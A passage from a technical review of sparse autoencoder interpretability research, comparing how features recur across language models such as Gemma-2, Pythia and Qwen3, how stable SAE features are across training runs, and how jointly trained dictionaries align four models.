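The layers that Lan and colleagues single out are at relative depths of 0.42 and 0.50, so both studies put the peak about halfway through each model, but neither can locate it much more precisely. The layers on either side of layer 19 in the table are 10 and 25, so the true peak could be anywhere from a quarter to 60% of the way through the 9B model. The table also skips the layers between 25 and 39, a third of the network. Son and colleagues call layer 39 the last one, but two more follow it.

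The scores fall by about half away from the middle layers. SVCCA was 0.64–0.71 across neighbouring middle layers, about 0.35 in early layers, and 0.37 on average for layer 39 of the 9B model. That average covers all the 2B layers in the comparison, most of them at a very different depth, so the score for layer 39 and a late 2B layer may be higher. RSA was 0.15–0.20 in the middle layers and below 0.08 in early and late ones. The lowest SVCCA scores, around 0.30, were still far above the 0.005–0.034 of random pairings. The early layers of the two models therefore arrange their features somewhat alike, but much less so than the middle layers.

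Another comparison by Lan and colleagues suggests that RSA is sensitive to small differences in depth. They compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version at layers 9, 20 and 31, and RSA was low unless both dictionaries came from the same layer. Layers of the 2B and 9B models never correspond exactly, so RSA may understate how similar the two models' features are.

Son and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that researchers could build interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model. The two models' residual stream vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so a dictionary needs at least a map from one space to the other. Chen and colleagues found that even with a fitted map, the 2B model's dictionary worked much worse in the 9B model.

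### Activation correlations are highest at the ends

Son and colleagues also averaged the activation correlations of the matched features for each pair of layers. Before any filtering, the highest average was 0.70, between layer 22 of the 2B model and layer 39 of the 9B model. Pairs of middle layers averaged 0.60 ± 0.07. Removing features that fire on punctuation and similar tokens raised the highest average to 0.74.

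The paper first says that filtering makes the higher correlation between middle layers more evident. A few lines later, it says that early and late layers are "strikingly" more similar than the others after filtering, with the highest correlations between layers 2 and 2, 6 and 6, and 22 and 39. These descriptions could both be accurate if middle layers match one another better than they match distant layers, while a few pairs at the ends match better still. The correlations quoted from before filtering support this for the late layers, but the paper doesn't give correlations for the two early pairs.

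The filter raised the average for some pairs of layers and lowered it for others. Suppose it removes half of the feature pairs. If the average rises from 0.70 to 0.74, the removed pairs averaged 0.66, slightly less than the rest. In many other combinations of layers, the average fell by 0.10–0.15. If it fell from 0.50 to 0.40, the removed pairs averaged 0.60, much more than the rest. Son and colleagues regard these combinations as random matches. A simpler reading is that punctuation features, such as one for commas, can have good matches at almost any depth, so they make up much of what two distant layers share. This would agree with Wang and colleagues, who found punctuation features among the best matches between Pythia and Mamba.

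The match between layer 6 of the 2B model and layer 6 of the 9B model is also at odds with the tendency of features to recur at equal relative depth. Layer 6 is 23% of the way through the 2B model, which corresponds to layer 10 in the 9B model. Son and colleagues included layer 10, but they list layer 6, not layer 10, among the best matches. The first steps of processing may take a similar number of layers in both models, however many layers follow. This is a single result from a coarse selection of layers, so testing the idea would require comparing every early layer.

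### How features can match while their geometry differs

A small example shows how two models can have exactly the same features and arrange them differently. Suppose each model has a feature for "dog", one for "cat" and one for "car", and each feature fires at a fixed strength on every occurrence of its word and nowhere else. All three activation correlations are exactly 1. The distances between the decoder directions could still be as follows, in arbitrary units:

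| Distance between the features for | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "cat" | 2 | 4 |
| "dog" and "car" | 3 | 3 |
| "cat" and "car" | 4 | 2 |

RSA correlates the rank order of the two columns. The ranks are 1, 2, 3 in model A and 3, 2, 1 in model B, so they differ by −2, 0 and 2. With three distances, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,\big((-2)^2 + 0^2 + 2^2\big)}{3\,(3^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{48}{24} = -1$$

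This is the lowest possible RSA, even though every feature has a perfect counterpart. In model A, the two animals are close together, while in model B the closest pair is "cat" and "car".

Features can also have a high RSA despite a low activation correlation. For example, three abstract features might vary unevenly in strength, so that each has a correlation of only 0.5 with its counterpart in the other model. The matching procedure still pairs them correctly, because their correlations with all other features are even lower. If the distances between the three features are 2, 3 and 4 in both models, RSA is 1. The abstract features therefore match better than the three words by RSA, but worse by activation correlation.

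SVCCA needs a different example, because linear transformations can turn any triangle into any other. Take four features that again match perfectly, for "dog", "dogs", "tree" and "trees". In model A, the axis along which the directions vary most separates animals from plants, and in model B it separates singular from plural:

| Position on the main axis | "dog" | "dogs" | "tree" | "trees" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
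| Model A | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The products of the positions are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which sum to 0, so an SVCCA that uses only the main axis is 0. If each model makes the other distinction along its second axis, an SVCCA that uses both axes is 1. The very low random scores in both Gemma studies suggest that the studies used only one or a few axes. A low SVCCA may therefore mean only that two models weight the same distinctions differently.

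Lan and colleagues point out that feature pairs with an average correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03. This remark is about their comparisons of Pythia models and of Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B. The example may be the outlying pair of Pythia layers whose score rose sharply once several features could no longer be matched to the same feature.

In the comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, changing the matching procedure also seems to have moved the two measures, average correlation and SVCCA, in opposite directions. Son and colleagues first let several features share a partner, then paired features one-to-one by repeatedly taking the most highly correlated pair still available. Some features lose their best match under one-to-one pairing, so the average correlation over the same features can only fall or stay the same. The highest SVCCA nevertheless rose from 0.69 to 0.73.

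By contrast, how partners are chosen matters little. Son and colleagues reported no significant change when they replaced Pearson correlation with cosine similarity or Euclidean distance. This is unsurprising for cosine similarity, which nearly equals Pearson correlation when features are inactive on most tokens.

### What this explains about early layers

The "dog", "cat" and "car" example would describe early layers if single-word features there already fire alike in both models but related words are not yet close together in either. None of this explanation's three assumptions has been fully tested on the Gemma models.

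It assumes that token-level features are concentrated where the correlations are highest. Liu and Deng provide some support for this, having found that features tied to particular input or output tokens are most common at the two ends of the Gemma-2 models. But *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that no layer of Gemma-2-2B contains more than 6% of the model's single-token features, when an even spread over its 26 layers would put 3.8% in each. In GPT-2 small, 331 of 364 such features (91%) were in layer 0. Part of this difference may come from the method, which identified single-token features by their decoder directions in Gemma and by their activations in GPT-2. The distribution also depends on the type of SAE, since with a different type the single-token features of Gemma-2-2B were concentrated in later layers.

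The explanation also assumes that token-level features cause the high correlations at the ends of the models. Unlike Wang and colleagues, who studied Pythia and Mamba, Son and colleagues did not separate their correlations by feature type. Late layers could match well for another reason, such as features that promote the same next token in both models.

Groups of features based on word lists partly test the remaining assumption, that single-word features have little common arrangement in early layers and more in the middle. Following Lan and colleagues, Son and colleagues collected features for words about emotions, countries, biology and other topics. They compared each group's arrangement in layers 6, 10, 14 and 17 of the 2B model with its arrangement in six layers of the 9B model. RSA was highest at layer 19 of the 9B model, where it reached about 0.30 for biology and 0.25 for countries.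 It was near zero at layers 2 and 39, and slightly negative for some groups.

These results are consistent with the explanation, because the groups consist largely of token-level features. But the earliest 2B layer in this test was layer 6, almost a quarter of the way through the model, so layer 2 of the 9B model may score near zero because the test included no 2B layer at a similar depth. A direct test would measure activation correlations and RSA for features of the same set of words in both models, first between layer 2 of each model and then between layers 14 and 19.

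"Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?" provides further indirect evidence by estimating intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of features varies. For single-token features in Gemma-2-2B, the estimate falls from 106.5 at layer 0 to 35.8 in the middle and is 42.1 at the end. The features therefore seem to be arranged more compactly after the first layers, as they would be if the model grouped related words. Two models may both arrange their features compactly but in different ways, so taking the same measurement on the 9B model would not show convergence without also comparing the distances between features in each model.

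### Combined and multi-word groups

In the word-list groups, agreement on particular concepts also varies between model pairs. Features for month names had an RSA of 0.76 between the two Pythia models but only about 0.25 between the Gemma-2 models. Months may form a circle in many models even if the models' dictionaries divide that circle differently.

Son and colleagues then merged pairs of groups to see whether larger sets of concepts are also arranged similarly:

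| Merged groups | Layers (2B and 9B) | SVCCA | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions and time | 10 and 10 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Nature and people | 10 and 10 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Countries and people | 10 and 19 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

They suggest that countries and people score badly because models are unlikely to group them together during training. The table is weak evidence for this, partly because the low score comes from a different pair of layers. The samples also seem to be small. If SVCCA follows a single axis, random scores of 0.13 and 0.17 correspond to about 40 and 23 feature pairs, few enough that a handful of features can change which axis is the main one.

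To study multi-word concepts, Son and colleagues joined words from two groups into phrases such as "happy child". They had the resources to test only one combination, emotions with time. For these phrases, layer 6 of the 2B model had an SVCCA of 0.27 with layer 2 of the 9B model and 0.53 with layer 10. In early layers, the phrases scored much higher than emotions or time alone, and they conclude that early layers represent phrases rather than single words.

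The random scores suggest another explanation. They were only 0.02, which on the same assumption corresponds to between 1,000 and 3,000 feature pairs, many times more than in the merged group for the same two topics. A set that large is unlikely to contain only features for phrases about emotions and time. It may include a broad sample of the dictionary, and its scores are close to those of whole dictionaries at similar depths. The conclusion about phrases would need evidence that the features fire on the phrase but not when either word appears alone.

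## Two dictionaries for one model: how much disagreement comes from the training of the dictionary

Training a second SAE on the same model shows how much of the disagreement between two models' dictionaries comes from the SAEs. In early 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 entries and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

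### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in the larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B.

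They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia activations. About 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of missing a match in each new SAE, the share would be far smaller:

$$0.58^8 \approx 0.013$$

So bad luck in a single training run does not explain the disagreement. Some features reappear almost every time and others almost never.

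Many features without a counterpart are still easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only that description could predict well where it fires. The algorithm paired it with a feature in the second SAE that fires on characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.10. The second SAE seems not to have learned the first feature.

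The geometric scores are no more reproducible. In Lan and colleagues' 2024 seed control, which compared dictionaries trained on Pythia-70m from different seeds, SVCCA averaged only 0.376. The score between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m was nearly as high, at 0.35, so this may be close to the highest score these dictionaries can reach. The limit does not apply to all dictionaries, since those for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B reached 0.70.

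### SAE type and size

In June 2026, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each single feature comes back. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 entries each. For feature $i$ of one SAE, they counted the share of the other 95 that contained a similar decoder direction:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\, d^{(k)}_j\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

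They call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average was about 0.75, well above the 42% in Pythia-160M. The two figures come from different models and different parts of the network, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to agree.

How much two dictionaries disagree depends heavily on the type of SAE. The table compares types at the same GPT-2 layer and dictionary size. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations for each token, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

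| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible but rebuild the activations less accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with a penalty on activation strength, and Wang and colleagues' control value for Pythia was 0.81 with their usual SAEs and lower with TopK. In every study that varied $k$, allowing more active features reduced stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme case in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, where they trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of Pythia-70m. About 64% of features were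 stable across three seeds at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and only 3% at $k=256$. At $k=256$, most features hardly ever fired, but even among the others only about 16% were stable.

The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 entries, the unstable share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. In Gemma-2-2B, the unstable share stayed below 5% at every size, while the stable share shrank. A control run at one dictionary size is therefore weak evidence about the disagreement at another.

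### Which features are stable

The evidence is mixed on whether features that fire more often are more stable, which would make sense because an SAE has more chances to learn them. In GPT-2, unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Paulo and Belrose found that all nine SAEs shared the features that fire most and none shared those that fire least, but between these extremes many unshared features fire more often than shared ones.

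Lim and colleagues compared frequency with five other properties that one can compute from a single SAE. They scored each property by the chance that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Frequency scored 0.610. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary:

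$$c_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N_{10}(i)} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

All six properties together reached 0.869. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected every SAE to find an isolated direction but each to divide a crowded region differently.

Most matches appear to be real, at least between SAEs that saw the same text in the same order. A crowded feature could pass the 0.7 threshold simply because the other dictionary has many directions nearby, so the activations of matched features were also compared. Their median correlation was 0.90, and it was higher for the most crowded tenth of features (0.95) than for the most isolated tenth (0.87). The second-best match in the other dictionary had a median correlation of no more than 0.03.

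The findings on token-level features are mixed. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that at layer 0 of GPT-2 the average cosine similarity between single-token features is 4.7 times that between other features. If this crowding has the same effect on reproducibility as it does in Pythia-70m, whole-word features should be among the most reproducible.

Unstable features in GPT-2 tend to concern the form of words. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, and "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features, against 11.3% for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the descriptions of unstable features and 32.0% of those of stable ones. Typical unstable features fire on words beginning with "Tor" or containing "cran". Stable features include ones for reflexive pronouns, the phrase "so as to", and words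 about peace and calm, as well as many for single words.

The two findings are compatible if how well features match between SAEs depends on whether they represent whole words or fragments of spelling, rather than tokens or themes. A fragment such as "Tor" can begin many unrelated words, and two SAEs may group those words differently. This would also fit an odd result in Wang and colleagues' seed control, where the simplest features matched slightly worse between two SAEs for the same Pythia model than features one level more complex.

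Some of the descriptions may be misleading, however. One unstable feature is described as firing on partial words with double letters in the middle, but the examples include "Phys" and "feat", which have none. When a feature responds to an arbitrary mixture of rare words, a language model asked to describe it may fall back on spelling. The link between spelling and instability could therefore arise partly because unstable features with no clear meaning are described in terms of spelling.

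### Stability by layer

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement at three layers of three models, using TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries. (The figures for layer 7 of GPT-2 differ slightly from those in the comparison of SAE types.)

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.33 | 33.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2 small | 7 | 0.58 | 44.7% | 8.0% |
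| GPT-2 small | 10 | 0.83 | 48.4% | 3.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 0.33 | 42.1% | 13.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 0.58 | 51.3% | 6.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 0.83 | 46.1% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 0.27 | 65.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 0.46 | 56.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 0.69 | 68.1% | 0.5% |

In Pythia-160M, the share of stable features is highest at the middle of the three layers. Paulo and Belrose found a similar pattern in the same model's feed-forward blocks, where overlap is almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. Lan and colleagues' similarity scores between Pythia models also peak in the middle layers, and differences in reproducibility between layers may account for part of that peak.

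The Gemma figures don't support that explanation for the peak between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The stable share in Gemma-2-2B is lowest at layer 12, near the depth where the geometric scores between the two models are highest. Still, the public Gemma-2 dictionaries are JumpReLU SAEs, and the table includes no layer from the first quarter of the model, where those scores are low.

Wang and colleagues found that activation correlation between Pythia and Mamba declines from early to late layers. SAE instability also seems unlikely to explain this decline. If a retrained SAE recovers late features at least as easily as early ones, the poorer match must have another cause, such as the greater complexity of late features. However, their SAEs used a penalty on activation strength rather than TopK, so this inference needs a layer-by-layer control with the same kind of SAE.

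### Different features in the same subspace

Two SAEs can describe the same part of a model's activation space with different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They estimated that the unstable features effectively use about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable features. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also captured the unstable features of the other SAEs almost as well as those SAEs' own main directions did.

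An artificial example shows how SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. The data had 32 dimensions and was built from 100 known features, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did recover the plane itself. Reconstruction needs directions that cover the plane, and many different sets of directions can do that.

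The evidence is less clear in GPT-2 than in the artificial case. A subspace of 450 to 500 dimensions covers about 60% of the available dimensions, so two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 60%. Gerasimov and colleagues also say their experiment does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

If two dictionaries often divide the same plane into different features, a feature-by-feature comparison will miss some of what two models have in common. Lan and colleagues' hypothesis that different features may span matching spaces would then also hold between two SAEs for one model. Their test handles this case poorly because SVCCA and RSA both start from pairs of individual features, and features that divide a plane differently have no correct partners.

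Unstable features also affect the model's predictions less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features from the SAE's reconstruction, taking out four times as many unstable features as stable ones to offset the unstable features' lower frequency. Removing the stable features still harmed predictions much more. They also pooled features from several SAEs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and trained briefly again. The resulting dictionary had few unstable features and explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. A study comparing two models could start from such dictionaries.

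### More training text

Longer training reduces disagreement between dictionaries, but only up to a point. In the GPT-2 setup, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept rising, though more and more slowly. In Pythia-70m, Lim and colleagues found that the stable share rose steeply, from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at 1 billion, excluding features that had a match in only some seeds.

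As an SAE is trained on more data, its reconstruction improves much sooner than the reproducibility of its features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 to 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as SAEs trained on 500 million. But for one type of SAE, only 2% of features at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million had a close counterpart in the 500-million-token version. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a dictionary's features would reappear in another dictionary trained on the same model.

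Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features. One condition is that the best possible dictionary is unique, apart from the order of its entries. In the plane example, many dictionaries are about equally good, so more data won't necessarily make SAEs agree.

### Very large activations

In many language models, a few values in the residual stream are enormous on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations can make a single direction account for nearly all the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

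In seven of the ten models, the features that raised loss most when set to zero were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole, the opposite of what one would expect. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on loss had no counterpart in a second SAE, compared with 27 of a random 50.

The cause is another case of many equally good solutions. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ a direction perpendicular to it. One SAE can rebuild a vector $a\,v$ with a single feature along $v$, but it can also use two features that point to either side:

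$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

If both features fire with strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their parts along $u$ cancel and they sum to exactly $a\,v$. A second SAE can do the same with another perpendicular direction $u'$. Any feature of the first pair then has a cosine similarity of $\cos^2\theta$ with any feature of the second. At $\theta = 60°$, this is 0.25, far below the threshold of 0.7, although both SAEs reconstruct the vector perfectly.

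The example also shows why these features look so important. Removing one of the two leaves its partner's sideways part uncancelled, which pushes the model's activations in a direction unrelated to the original vector. A penalty on total strength favours the single feature, because at 60° the pair needs twice as much in total. Adding such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 features that reappeared from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction.

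Delisle and Tan propose a simpler correction, subtracting the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 with a counterpart from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also worked for dictionaries trained jointly on two sets of activations. Agreement across the whole dictionary changed much less, from 46.6% to 44.3% in GPT-2 and from 47.8% to 61.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so massive activations are not the main reason two SAEs differ.

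These results can be reconciled with the apparently conflicting finding that unstable features matter little. The features that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and Gerasimov and colleagues removed features at random, so this group would barely affect their averages.

Comparisons between models are most at risk when researchers select features by importance or judge success by variance explained. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In the rotation test of *Features of SAEs are universal*, random noise did about as well as real vectors, possibly because one direction holds more than three quarters of the variance in Pythia-70m's middle layer. The two Gemma-2 models are the least affected of the ten, and their most important features reappeared 87–92% of the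 time without any correction.

### What removing a single-token feature does

Even when two dictionaries contain a feature for the same word, the two features may affect the model differently. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* tested this in six models, using public dictionaries from several families (groups of SAEs that share a training recipe). The researchers subtracted a feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever it fired and measured how the model's score for that feature's token changed. They compared this change with the effect of removing other features of similar strength.

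In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary, removing single-token features lowered the score significantly more. But most individual effects were small. Among features for content nouns, the largest group, only 13% changed the token's score by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of features for numbers.

The effect of removing a feature depends strongly on its depth. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature lowered its token's score by an average of 0.18 to 0.26 in the last quarter of the layers, but by only 0.006 to 0.02 in the first quarter. Early removals instead disrupted the layers that followed, causing 7 to 16 times as much total disruption as late removals. An early and a late feature for the same word can therefore have similar activations but quite different functions.

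The families differed too. With Llama Scope, a collection for Llama-3.1-8B that the study also applied to a related DeepSeek model, the token kept roughly its previous rank at the same layer after 96–98% of removals, as if other features could stand in for the missing one. With Gemma Scope, the corresponding collection for Gemma models, it did so after 62–71% of removals for the two Gemma-2 models and 91% for Gemma-3-1B. No model in this comparison had dictionaries from both collections, so the difference could come from the models. A different kind of SAE for Gemma-3-1B gave 68% rather than 91%, which is better evidence that the dictionary matters because the model is the same.

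The number of single-token features found also depends on the search method. A search based on activations found almost none in Llama Scope, while one based on decoder directions found 2,872 across Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. The number of token-level features that two models appear to share could therefore vary with the search method or the SAE recipe, even if the models process words similarly.

### Which comparisons have a seed control

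A type of feature can seem not to recur across models merely because SAEs find it unreliably. Suppose that 90% of whole-word features and 50% of thematic features reappear when a second SAE is trained on the same model, and that 81% and 45% have counterparts in a different model. Whole-word features then match across models almost twice as often as thematic ones, but both rates are 90% of their within-model values, so changing the model reduces matching by the same proportion for both types. Each feature type and each layer therefore needs its own within-model control, with the same kind of SAE, dictionary size and amount of training text as the cross-model comparison.

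The cross-model studies meet this standard to very different degrees:

| Study | Control for the training of the dictionary |
|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Model and dictionary change together, so their effects stay mixed |
| Wang and colleagues | Second set of SAEs for Pythia-160M, with results by feature complexity |
| Lan and colleagues | Second set of SAEs for Pythia-70m, but not for the Gemma models |
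| Son and colleagues | None reported |
| Chen and colleagues | One dictionary serves both models, so there is nothing to match |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | None reported |
| Ognev and colleagues | Second SAE for one Qwen3 model |

Chen and colleagues' results depend on which features the transferred dictionary contains. Repeating the transfer with a second dictionary for GPT-2 small would test whether structural features again transfer more evenly than semantic ones.

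A shared random seed can also inflate the similarity between dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so two SAEs of the same size may stay similar partly because they began with the same directions. This could affect a comparison between Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version, whose vectors have the same number of dimensions. It is less of a concern when comparing Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, because their directions have 2,304 and 3,584 dimensions and cannot start out identical.

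## One dictionary for four models: token-level and abstract features in a shared space

Even two SAEs trained on the same model learn somewhat different features, so matching separately trained dictionaries tends to understate what two models have in common. Joint training avoids the matching step by giving all the models one dictionary, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model.

Researchers at Anthropic introduced this design in 2024 as the crosscoder, which merges the models' encoder outputs into a single strength per feature. They and others used it mostly to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary on three vision models. At each training step, one randomly chosen model encodes an image, and each of the three decoders reconstructs its own model's activations from the result.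 The shared features ranged from colours and textures to whole objects. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) built a system for image models and image-text models that makes all models activate the same dictionary entries for the same input. Their measure of concept agreement reached 0.80, compared with 0.22 for a universal SAE, but requiring the same entries guarantees part of that gain.

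### Aligning the text and choosing features together

Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary jointly on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from four developers and use four tokenizers. To match positions in the text across models, they extended a method from Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). The method steps through the token sequences in parallel, and where one model has the token "1989" and another has "198" and "9", it extends the shorter piece until both cover the same text. It then takes each model's residual stream vector at the last token of its piece. In 93% of cases, the piece was a single token in every model. The training data was 3.9 million of these matched positions from educational web pages.

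Each encoder gives all 32,768 entries a strength. Write $a_m$ for the list of strengths from model $m$. In half of the training steps, the four models jointly determine which 128 entries are active:

$$I = \text{TopK}_{128}\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{4}\frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\Big)$$

Dividing by the length $\lVert a_m\rVert$ gives the models equal weight. The typical lengths of their residual stream vectors differ by a factor of about a thousand, and without the division, Gemma-3 contributed 93% of the sum.

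In the other half of the steps, one randomly chosen model selects the entries for all four. This prepares the dictionary for ordinary use, when someone runs only one model. When Gemma-3 selected entries alone, its reconstruction score was 0.155 in an early version without these steps, compared with 0.727 with them.

Each model keeps its own strengths for the selected entries, and the training minimizes

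$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m} E\big(x_m,\hat{x}_m\big) + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{m\neq m'} E\big(x_{m'},\hat{x}_{m\to m'}\big)$$

plus a small term that revives inactive entries. $E$ is the squared error divided by the squared length of the original vector. The first sum covers each model's reconstruction of its own vector. In the second, $\hat{x}_{m\to m'}$ is a reconstruction of model $m'$'s vector from model $m$'s strengths, after rescaling. A low error there requires an entry to stand for much the same thing in both models.

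### How closely the four models agree

When each model selects its own entries, the shared dictionary explains 80.3% of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of the 83.1% explained by four separately trained SAEs. Universal SAEs and SPARC, trained on the same data, explain 76.0% and 61.3%.

An entry's strengths in two models have a median correlation of 0.785, again with entries selected separately for each model. Separately trained SAEs matched afterwards reached 0.428 on the same text, so the shared dictionary's figure is 1.8 times as high. It is also slightly higher than the 0.770 between two SAEs for the same Qwen3 model. The Qwen3 figure includes the disagreement between two dictionaries and the shared figure doesn't, so this difference doesn't mean that the four models resemble one another more than Qwen3 resembles itself.

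For a typical token, all four models select 59 of the same 128 entries, compared with about three by chance. The number stays between 52 and 60 when Ognev and colleagues group tokens by frequency, type of content or position in the text, so common tokens are not the main reason for the overlap.

The median correlation was 0.72 on Wikipedia articles, which the dictionary had not seen in training. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the sharing is a property of the models rather than of the training text. The test supports this for the dictionary's training text, but it can't rule out that the language models are alike because they all learned from similar web pages.

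### Word-level features and a search for abstract ones

In each model, only 1.3–1.7% of entries count as single-token detectors, and for the median entry, the most common token accounts for 12% of the 50 strongest activations. These low figures are expected, because the main experiment was run about 85% of the way through each model, where features for particular input tokens are rare.

Even so, Ognev and colleagues found mainly word-level features when they browsed the strongest activations. The two observations are compatible because a word-level feature can cover several words. One such feature fires on prepositions and articles such as "of", "in" and "the".

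The closest matches they show are for single words and marks. They looked for rare entries, active on 20 to 99 of 100,000 tokens, whose 15 strongest positions were identical in all four models. The six examples they print are "free", "bar", the letter "i", a comma with a quotation mark, and two separate entries for "United". This agrees with Wang and colleagues' result for Pythia and Mamba, but the selection favours simple features, because an abstract feature whose strength varies a little between models would hardly ever have the same top 15 positions in all four.

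Features that are not tied to one token can also have the same meaning across models. Ognev and colleagues picked 250 entries that all four models used, whose activation strengths correlated well across models, and whose strongest activations fell on varied tokens. They added 30 token detectors and chose 90 entries from the combined set. For each entry, they wrote a separate label from each model's strongest examples before comparing the four labels. The labels described the same concept for 88 of the 90 entries. The researchers classified 24 of the entries as lexical, 51 as related to phrases or syntax, and 15 as related to abstract topics or patterns of discourse.

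Most of these entries were included only if their correlation was high, so the result shows that abstract features that fire together usually mean the same thing. It doesn't estimate how many abstract features fire together.

To find abstract features that browsing misses, they searched for 13 families of concepts that earlier interpretability studies had reported. For each family, they wrote eight matched pairs of texts and looked for entries that responded to the intended difference in all four models. If each model's response were equally likely to go either way, one entry in 16, or about 2,000 of the dictionary's entries, would pass by chance, so they ranked the entries by their weakest response across the four models and checked the best ones against new text. Most candidates failed, often because they responded to a related topic instead of the concept.

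Six features remained. The last column gives each feature's correlation between the four original models and Hunyuan-1.8B, another developer's model that Ognev and colleagues added after training.

| Feature | Words in its strongest examples | Correlation with Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mood | "would" | 0.96–0.98 |
| Positive appraisal | "superb", "magnificent", "marvelous" | 0.87–0.88 |
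| Calls to action | "Give", "Use", "Listen" | 0.85–0.86 |
| Negative feeling | "terrible", "harsh", "grotesque" | 0.80–0.84 |
| Hedging | "perhaps", "probably", "be" after "may" | 0.76–0.79 |
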